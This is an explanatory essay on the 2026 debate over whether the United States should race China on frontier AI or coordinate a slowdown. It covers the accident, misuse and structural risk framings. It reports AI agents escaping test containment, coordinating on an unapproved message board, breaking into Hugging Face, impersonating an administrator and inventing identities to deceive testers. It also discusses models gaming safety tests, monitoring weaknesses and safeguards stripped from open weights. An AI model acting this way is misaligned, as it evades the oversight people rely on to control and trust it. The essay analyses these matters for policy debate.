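# Racing to stay ahead of hostile states or coordinating to slow frontier AI

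## What the two sides disagree about

The United States and China are both building very capable AI, and people who take its dangers seriously disagree about how to respond. The disagreement is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Supporters of the stay-ahead position think the gravest danger is that a hostile state, usually taken to be China, gets the most powerful AI first, so the United States and its allies must keep a lead. The slow-down position holds that the race is the greater danger, because a developer with a competitor close behind has a reason to cut safety work, and that the rivals must therefore slow down or halt together.

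Supporters of the two positions disagreed publicly in September 2026. On September 12, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking developers to "pace the frontier". *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains the phrase as slowing development until safety work and independent oversight can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they backed the idea but did not help fill in the details. Two days later, President Donald Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

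Trump took the same position at the United Nations on September 22, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

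Yet the same government was asking China to cooperate. On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026), and he presented the idea as a communication channel, well short of a treaty. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks left out export controls, the US rules that limit which chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to China. Stanciuc noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that Beijing had wanted to reopen those rules more consistently than anything else. By the end of the week the two governments had agreed to set up an incident channel (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

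From the stay-ahead position, these three decisions are consistent. Binding global rules would constrain whoever is ahead, and giving up chip controls would help whoever is behind, while a line for reporting incidents does little to reduce the lead. A supporter of the slow-down position would say that two governments acknowledged a common danger that week but left alone the competition that increases it.

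China does not clearly belong to either side. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the attitude of China's leader, Xi Jinping. But neither China nor the United States joined when leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, urged binding safety measures for advanced AI (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

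### The technology and the people building it

A frontier AI model may be ordinary within a year, so anyone writing a rule or treaty about "the frontier" has to specify how to recognize it. Frontier AI might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The dispute is heated largely because of the belief that whoever builds one of these first could gain an advantage that nobody else can undo, or could lose control of what they have built.

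The term "superintelligence" became ambiguous in September 2026, when Trump announced that "super intelligence" would be the official name for all AI. The White House said Xi had also agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers still use the word more narrowly, and their proposals to ban superintelligence do not refer to chatbots.

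An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter. After release, its developer cannot recall it or monitor what people do with it. Other companies keep their weights private and let customers use their models only through the company's own service. Rivals can still copy some of a private model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that the US government has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation". Open weights and distillation both complicate the idea of a lead, because a rival may acquire part of an ability without repeating the work behind it.

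The leading American developers, or labs, are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their main Chinese counterparts are Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; DeepSeek, whose R1 model upset stock markets in January 2025; Z.ai, which makes the GLM series; and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The labs are not simply arms of their governments. Roytburg writes that Trump singled out Amodei by name when he rejected the slowdown, and that the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The US government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests both Chinese and American models, so people arguing about who is ahead regularly cite its results.

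### Accident, misuse and structural risk

To a large extent, the two sides are describing different dangers. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) offers a useful way to separate them, reporting that most analysts at the time sorted AI's dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is harm from people or states who deliberately use AI to do damage. The usual examples then were faked videos for political disruption and drones turned into mobile bombs. Accident risk is harm from AI that behaves in ways its makers did not intend. The standard example in 2019 was a self-driving car that misread the road, but the category now also covers loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the enclosed systems where the company was testing them, used an unapproved message board to work together, and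 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents captured only the last step in the causal chain, so they added a structural perspective. Structural risk, in the sense that matters for an AI race, is the risk of harm from the incentives that competition creates, even when nobody intends damage. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a crisis that many states saw as defensive into a general war.

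Their best modern example is a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. Commentators had initially blamed the car's vision system. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit, and the engineers felt pressure to impress him. Better engineers might have helped, but so would a setting in which engineers could be cautious without appearing to fail.

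Within one country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change competitive conditions for every company at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no authority can do the same between countries. An official worried about a rival country can therefore knowingly accept a danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, on weapons that choose their own targets. Work knew the accident risk, and he thought the United States would turn to such weapons only "if it turns out our adversaries do" and their machine speed left it at a disadvantage.

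The boundaries between the categories are unclear. In a forum thread titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, participants argued over whether an unintended catastrophe caused by negligence counts as an accident. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, it was the word "structural" that suggested no particular person or organization was at fault. This is a fair worry about the structural perspective, since a lab that cuts corners can always blame the race. It seems better to use the categories to identify different remedies than to sort disasters into types, and a single disaster may need more than one remedy.

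### From the danger to the remedy

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the misuse perspective directs attention to a malicious individual's motivations, incentives or access. The core of the stay-ahead position is to apply this perspective to a hostile state, a short step that Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not take themselves. Outsiders have little hope of changing such a state's motives. They can try to limit its access by withholding chips and guarding the weights of the best models, and they can try to change its incentives by holding stronger AI of their own for defense and deterrence. Both are easier for whoever is ahead in AI. A slowdown therefore looks perverse, because it restrains the people who would have used the technology responsibly without restraining the hostile state.

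The structural perspective begins from the opposite assumption, that in many situations changing one actor's behavior would barely change the level of risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. If the most careful lab slows down alone, the others carry on and it is no longer at the front. "Shifting people's behavior in a coordinated way" might work instead. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had norms and institutions in mind and did not call for a halt to frontier AI, so the case for slowing down extends their argument beyond what they endorsed.

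The same reasoning counts against slowing down alone. Trump has objected that a slowdown would help China catch up, which is clearly a strong objection to a purely American slowdown. It counts against a joint slowdown only if one also assumes that China would refuse to join, or would agree and then cheat.

Both sides use accident risk to support their position. A supporter of staying ahead can argue that a careful leader with time to spare is the best protection against a disastrous mistake. A supporter of slowing down can reply that leaders under pressure use that time to go faster. The White House's case for staying ahead mostly skips the issue. Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", and he and his allies dismiss safety concerns as overblown or self-serving, as Garekar reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). The case for staying ahead does not depend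 on that view, and many of its supporters worry a good deal about accidents. People can also worry about more than one danger. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control to the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), and Amodei named misuse and loss of control at the same meeting.

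When the competitors are states, international relations scholars call the trap that the structural perspective describes a security dilemma. One state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind, so both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. The dilemma is worst where defense and attack look alike. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to computer networks, where states already feel pressure to break into each other's systems first, and where many analysts fear that AI will help attackers more than defenders. A model that can find flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. ABC News reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has made this complaint about American models, naming Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to turn software flaws into weapons.

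An offer of restraint can look like an attempt to gain an advantage. Within days of Amodei's essay, Trump called the slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, and Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy, as Hsiao describes in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026). They could not both have been right about who stood to gain. But such mutual suspicion is a security dilemma only if both states mainly want safety. If one is set on domination, the other's fear is accurate and reassurance would not help.

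### Where the positions part

A joint slowdown would lower the chance of a catastrophic accident by some amount, but it might raise the chance that a hostile state ends up ahead. A simple way to compare the two is to multiply each change by how bad the outcome would be, and to favor slowing down if the product for accidents is larger. This comparison leaves out a lot, including misuse by terrorists. Nobody has reliable figures for any of the four numbers, so two people with the same values can end up on opposite sides. Most of their disagreement is about five questions.

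- How bad would a rival's victory be? Someone who expects a permanent worldwide dictatorship will run large risks to prevent it. Someone who expects a richer and stronger China that other states could still deter will run much smaller ones.
- How much does racing add to accident risk? If AI would go wrong about as often at a gentler pace, slowing down buys little. If haste causes many of the failures, or leaves no time to fix them, it could buy a great deal.
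- Is China racing for the same goal? The case for hurrying assumes a competitor who is also trying to build AGI or superintelligence. Without one, the United States would be taking the risks of a race mostly against itself.
- How large is the US lead? The usual measure is time: how long ago the best US model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. A lead of years would leave room for caution, and a lead of weeks would leave almost none.
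- Could anyone check an agreement? Verification means ways for each party to confirm that the others are keeping their word. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what a workable norm needs: a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor them and the political means to punish whoever crosses them. They thought it possible even between tense rivals, and offered the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as one of their precedents, with the caution that such arrangements may hold only "for a while".

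## The case for staying ahead of hostile states

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Two months later he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries' new dialogue would cover incidents and methods for testing advanced models. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and Bessent treats cooperation as compatible with competition.

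Bessent mostly gives the conclusion. The reasoning is in longer texts, and three of them matter most. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *The Free World Must Prevail* in 2024 as a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and his company followed in May with Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which contrasts a future in which democracies lead with one in which China has nearly caught up. Combined, they make roughly this argument:

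1. Within a few years, AI could give whoever controls the best of it a decisive advantage over other states and over its own citizens.
2. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would probably use that advantage to entrench its rule and coerce other countries.
3. Only comparably powerful AI could defend against it.
4. No agreement can reliably stop the party from building it.
5. The United States and its allies can get there first, and would face more limits on abusing what they had built.
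6. They must therefore keep a lead.

A critic can deny any of the first five. The first is a forecast. Aschenbrenner argues for the second from the CCP's record, but concedes that he does not know its intentions. Supporters of a joint slowdown reject the fourth. The fifth is open to doubt because even Amodei ranks democracies second, after the CCP, among those he fears might use AI to seize power. AI tools need few people to operate them, so a government could get around the safeguards that normally keep its army and intelligence services from turning on the public. Amodei would still arm democracies with AI, but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

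Several of these writers stand to gain if readers agree. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and it asks for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which would hold those competitors back. Quartz described Amodei's warning as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital". Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essays, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. A course page at Aalborg University puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion. These interests don't make the writers wrong, but they are a reason to rely on evidence that outsiders can check. The fullest collection of that evidence is in *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported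 the work.

### Repression without enforcers

Autocrats have always needed other people to watch the population, make arrests and, as a last resort, shoot. Those people can refuse, and sometimes they join a coup. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove the need for them.

Amodei describes how a government could use AI to suppress dissent. An AI that could break into any computer system and interpret the conversations it found there could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so outright. AI companions that a citizen had used for years could reshape that citizen's opinions. Swarms of armed drones could follow anyone who still resisted. Aschenbrenner adds that robotic police and soldiers could obey one leader perfectly, which would end the threat of coups and uprisings and might make a dictatorship permanent for the first time. He objects to this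 without assuming that Western values are right. He writes that he does not know what the right values are, and therefore wants societies to remain able to correct their mistakes.

There is good evidence that AI already makes repression easier. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Remler cites a leaked dataset from a server linked to the Chinese company Baidu, containing prompts for AI models to sort online content into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring". Human censors still do this work, though AI makes them faster, and the state is still far from being able to do without police.

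It is also unclear how much an American lead would help. Remler points out that better US models have no effect on AI surveillance inside China, and Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there. Withholding chips might still slow it down.

Amodei admits that Chinese citizens would suffer most from the CCP's AI. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* replies that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. This seems right as far as it goes. A case that China threatens other countries needs evidence of how it behaves toward them, and Anthropic cites Chinese hacking of foreign governments and companies and the export of surveillance technology to other autocrats. Whether that record points to world domination or to ordinary great-power conduct is a judgment about the CCP, and facts about AI can't settle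 it.

### The military balance

Aschenbrenner's model for a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The US-led coalition, with roughly equal numbers but weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

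He then argues that AI could very quickly open a gap like the one in 1991. If superintelligent researchers squeezed a century of military progress into less than a decade, each year of lead would be worth more than ten years of ordinary development, so a lead of two or three years would reproduce that gap. If AI improved itself fast enough, he thinks a lead of months might be enough.

A state facing defeat could still threaten to use nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even this threat, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and factories that produce thousands of interceptors. Amodei says such methods may prove infeasible, but that the stakes are too high to rely on that. He also raises the possibility that a country could fall to surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment at which a nuclear threat would make sense.

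The argument's weak point is the step from inventing a weapon to having an army that can use it. Anthropic asserts that a regime with a new capability in targeting or drone coordination could field it "in weeks, not years". Remler's evidence suggests it would take longer. Chinese military procurement records show growing use of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and a university that works closely with the armed forces has filed patents that use DeepSeek to improve decisions by drone swarms. But large models need more power than weapons can carry, models accessed over a network respond too slowly, and jamming degrades both. Commanders also have to learn when to trust the software. Remler finds Chinese models good enough for now for selective use in planning and intelligence analysis, and he calls the remaining obstacles engineering and bureaucratic problems that time can solve.

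A six-month lead in the laboratory means little on the battlefield if armies take five years to absorb a new model. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on AI speeding up manufacturing, testing and training as well as research. He does predict robot factories, but that is a further forecast beyond faster research.

### First access to hacking tools

For cyberattacks, it clearly matters who gets a capable AI model first. A software flaw is most useful to an attacker before anyone has repaired it. Whoever first has a model that can find such flaws can use it to break into systems, or to repair the flaws before others have a comparable tool.

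Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. One Chinese analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model this capable first, the CCP would have had first access and could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure.

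However, the threat can begin before China takes the lead. Remler describes a largely automated hacking campaign, probably Chinese, whose operators used Anthropic's model. Anthropic could detect them and cut them off, which nobody can do when attackers run a model on their own machines. In data up to April 2026, Remler found that leading Chinese models could handle simple security tasks but needed human guidance for attacks with many steps. He expected them to manage more on their own before the end of the year.

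Bessent said on November 20 that a continued American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Remler would agree only in part, because he thinks a Chinese system that could run a fully automated attack would increase the danger no matter how much American systems improved. The two views are compatible if defenders use the lead to fix vulnerabilities. A six-month lead would give them six months to do this, but the fixes would help only if hospitals and water companies installed them.

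### Open weights and removable safeguards

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals out again at little cost. Anthropic fears that open-weight releases will help terrorists and hostile governments with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner made a similar point about stolen weights. He wrote that North Korea has a biological weapons program, and that its main limit may be how much its small circle of scientists can do. A hostile state in that position could benefit from stolen weights without leading in AI.

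Chinese models make the problem worse because many had weak safeguards to start with. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8% for American reference models. An earlier DeepSeek model scored 38.6% on the text-only questions of a practical virology test, while trained virologists averaged 22.6%. Remler also found that safeguards could nearly disappear between versions. Tencent's models went from refusing 98% of harmful biology questions to refusing 6%, and ByteDance's went from 96% to 7%. Refusal rates recovered after public tests exposed the drop.

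These figures support tighter safeguards more directly than they support an American lead. Remler acknowledges that American open-weight models share the basic weakness. A wider lead would have some value because it would delay when a given dangerous ability becomes free to download, but it would not prevent that from happening. An engineered epidemic would threaten China too, so the risk is also a reason for Beijing to cooperate.

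Supporters of staying ahead disagree about open weights. The Trump administration's 2025 plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, encourages American developers to release open-weight models. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that more open American AI was key to pushing back against China, as Revell (2026) reported in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. His concern was which country supplies the world's AI. CNAS (2026) estimated in April that Chinese models had grown from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% a year later. Anthropic was concerned with what malicious users could do with downloaded models, and American models would be just as useful to them.

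Remler considers this spread a danger in itself. Companies and ministries that build on Chinese models may find them costly to replace, and the models also express the party's views. When CAISI asked 190 questions in Chinese about China's history and politics, R1-0528 reflected CCP talking points in 25.7% of its answers, up from 9.3% for the version released four months earlier. American models did so in under 4%. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a partial translation of *Red Lines*, opens with an editors' note that calls the report a product of confrontational thinking, meant to lobby Washington to suppress China. The note adds that the United States has itself used the world's dependence on its software as a weapon, against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

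Remler is very worried about Chinese AI, but he doesn't think a wider American lead would be enough protection. It would reduce some of these risks, he writes, but "in none would it eliminate risk". He wants the US government to assess what Chinese models can do rather than how far behind they are, and to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release. He argues that focusing on the gap breeds complacency when the lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

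### Must the United States be first, and must it hurry?

People who make this case often treat three claims as one: that a hostile state must not be first, that the United States must be first, and that speed is the way to ensure it. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

The second claim follows from the first only if the alternatives are ruled out. The rivals might agree not to build the most dangerous systems, or several powers might hold similar AI and deter one another. Anthropic narrows the list of contenders by noting that only the United States and China have well-funded, highly talented labs at the frontier. Amodei, writing in January, rules out an agreement, arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped and that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. If he is right, some country will build these systems first, and it should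 be the United States.

A balance of power is harder to dismiss. Premise 3, that only comparable AI can defend against powerful AI, is an argument for keeping level with rivals. Amodei argues for leading them because each generation of AI can help design the next, so a small lead may grow until nobody can close it. He also fears that rival powers in balance could each repress their own people undisturbed. The first worry depends on how strongly AI improves itself. The second is real, but an American lead would fix it only if the United States used that lead to change how other countries govern themselves. Amodei does hope that a dominant coalition of democracies could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses.

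The two main texts also disagree about what being first would mean. Aschenbrenner sees something like a finish line, after which the leader's advantage is decisive. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects an "ongoing contest for advantage". On that view, the United States would have to stay ahead for as long as the contest lasts, which makes a short sprint look much less sensible.

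The third claim, about speed, is the weakest, because holding back a rival widens a lead as surely as moving faster does. Amodei calls a ban on selling chips and chipmaking tools to China perhaps the most important action, and says it could give democracies time to build AI more carefully. Anthropic wants the government to close gaps in the chip controls, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad. None of these measures requires training the next model sooner. Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand was for security. In June 2024 he predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP within 12 to 24 months. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) singled out that forecast. Near the end of that period, Anthropic said Chinese labs were close behind because of their talent, loopholes in the chip controls and distillation.

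Copying also weakens the case for haste. If Chinese labs advance partly by training on American models, faster American releases help them advance too. A month's delay in the United States would then shorten its lead by less than a month, because the delay would also slow the Chinese labs.

Speed nevertheless dominates official policy. The Action Plan aims for "global dominance" and begins with removing "red tape and onerous regulation", although it also calls for export controls and for research into understanding and controlling AI. Its introduction, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. That is a reason to want more data centers and customers, but it has little to do with who first builds superintelligence and even less with preventing a dictatorship. Trump has also directed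 his warnings about China at people who want to restrict data centers.

Haste makes sense only when AI is about to start improving itself rapidly, China is close behind, and the United States has already done what it can to hold China back. Anyone who argues for haste should have to show that all three conditions hold.

### If the AI itself is the danger

All of this assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it, which many researchers doubt. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could harm everyone, including the country that won the race to build it.

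Supporters of staying ahead argue that somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, so the most careful developers should be in front. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years partly so that the United States could pause for six months at a critical point to check that its systems were safe. Anthropic makes a similar argument, and expects close competition to push companies into releasing models early and to make governments reluctant to regulate. Supporters of coordination worry about the same structural risk, but supporters of staying ahead see it as a reason to widen the lead.

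The answer depends on American developers being more careful than Chinese ones. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. American labs disclose far more. But most of Anthropic's evidence concerns misuse, specifically whether a model refuses to help malicious people. It is weak evidence of whether a lab could keep control of a system much more capable than its staff, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, an American lab. Amodei acknowledges that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with the need to stay ahead.

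Being first is also not enough. Suppose a careful lab builds superintelligence safely, and a careless one builds its own a year later. The second system is still dangerous unless the first lab or its government can stop it or defend against it. Aschenbrenner saw this and wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. Once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. China would have to accept those terms from a rival that, by his account, could by then destroy its nuclear deterrent.

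## The case that the race itself is the danger

Aschenbrenner's plan ends with the United States offering China terms from a position of strength. Supporters of slowing down doubt that anyone would hold that position, because the winner might not control the AI it had built. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued this in a 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*. He wrote that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that the competition to build AGI is a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either finishes it.

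The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody yet knows how to reliably control AI much more capable than people.
2. Losing control of such a system could be a disaster for every country, including the one that built it.
3. Learning to control it will take time, and nobody can say how much.
4. Competition rewards developers and governments for spending less time on that work and for taking risks they would otherwise refuse.
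5. Racing therefore raises the chance of a disaster that no state wins.
6. One competitor's restraint does little while the others carry on, so the rivals must slow down together.

Unlike the case for staying ahead, this argument does not depend on what the CCP intends, which is an advantage. However, the fifth step does not establish how much racing raises the chance of disaster, so the argument does not settle whether the risk is worth taking.

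Supporters also disagree about how much to slow down. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The ban would not cover ordinary AI products. Signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, would settle for much less. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that even holding progress at today's pace could be a win, because the companies are trying to go much faster.

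### Why control is in doubt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the first premise in its most extreme form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals into it, and they cannot read from those numbers what the model will pursue in unfamiliar situations. Testing is of limited help because a capable model with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well during the test.

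Yudkowsky and Soares add that there may be only one try. If an AI were strong enough to stop people from correcting it, they could not learn from the failure and try again, the way engineers can after a bridge collapses. Methods developed on weaker systems would therefore have to work the first time on a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. The case against racing does not require such certainty, since even a one-in-ten chance of that result would be reason enough to slow down.

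Many people in the field give odds of about that size. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A 2024 survey covered 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, and over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites this survey in response to critics, who often dismiss such warnings as hype from companies with something to sell.

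The survey is good evidence that the worry is sincere and widespread, but weaker evidence that the number is right, because nobody has a method for calculating it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way even to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

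The incidents of 2026 are more concrete. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on their tasks. They made some edits from an account whose name looked like the administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of an identical-looking Latin one. In another, agents invented human identities and used them to try to deceive people during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Moody (2026) describes both incidents in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* and objects to the word "rogue" as misleading anthropomorphism.

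He has a point. According to Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, which is a much smaller aim than running the world. But the first premise is about control, and in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), Bengio stressed that the agents had acted against instructions. Whatever the reason, their developers had not managed to keep today's systems within their limits.

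### Safe because limited

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, that severe misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from any misalignment that remains. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. The company's previous report rated it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists.

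METR, an independent organization that assesses risks from AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. The reviewers thought on balance that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

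Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. The review still matters a good deal for the argument about racing. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do very much, it becomes less safe as it improves, and the labs are competing to improve their models. One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

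In November, METR examined the risks from AI that does AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews show that one of the more safety-minded labs could not, in 186 pages, persuade a sympathetic outsider that its safeguards were what kept people safe. They do not show that control will fail on more capable systems.

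### How competition wears down caution

The fourth premise is that competition gives developers an incentive to cut safety measures. The Uber engineers who switched off their car's emergency brake were worried about looking worse than their competitors, and supporters of a slowdown think AI labs respond to competition in the same way.

Safety work is easy to cut because the model usually seems fine without it. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The launch came a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. GPT-4o did not cause a disaster, but a habit of fitting safety tests to the launch date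 would be much more dangerous with a model capable of causing one.

Competition can also lead companies to release products before they understand them. In February 2023 Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to users, hoping to take search business from Google. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations, which it could not have done with an open-weight model.

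Rivals then match each other's risks. A few weeks before the Bing launch, The New York Times reported on a Google presentation in which the company said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Labs have since written similar provisions into their safety policies. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, allows the company, under some conditions, to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the third version of Anthropic's equivalent policy drops the company's earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Each policy makes sense for one company, since holding back achieves little once another has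 released a similarly dangerous system. But if every lab may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful lab sets the standard for all of them.

Secrecy makes this harder for anyone else to correct. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It said the information "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This may well have been responsible, since publishing the details could have sped up the race. But it also meant that, because of competition, the public could not see much of the best evidence for a judgment about its own safety.

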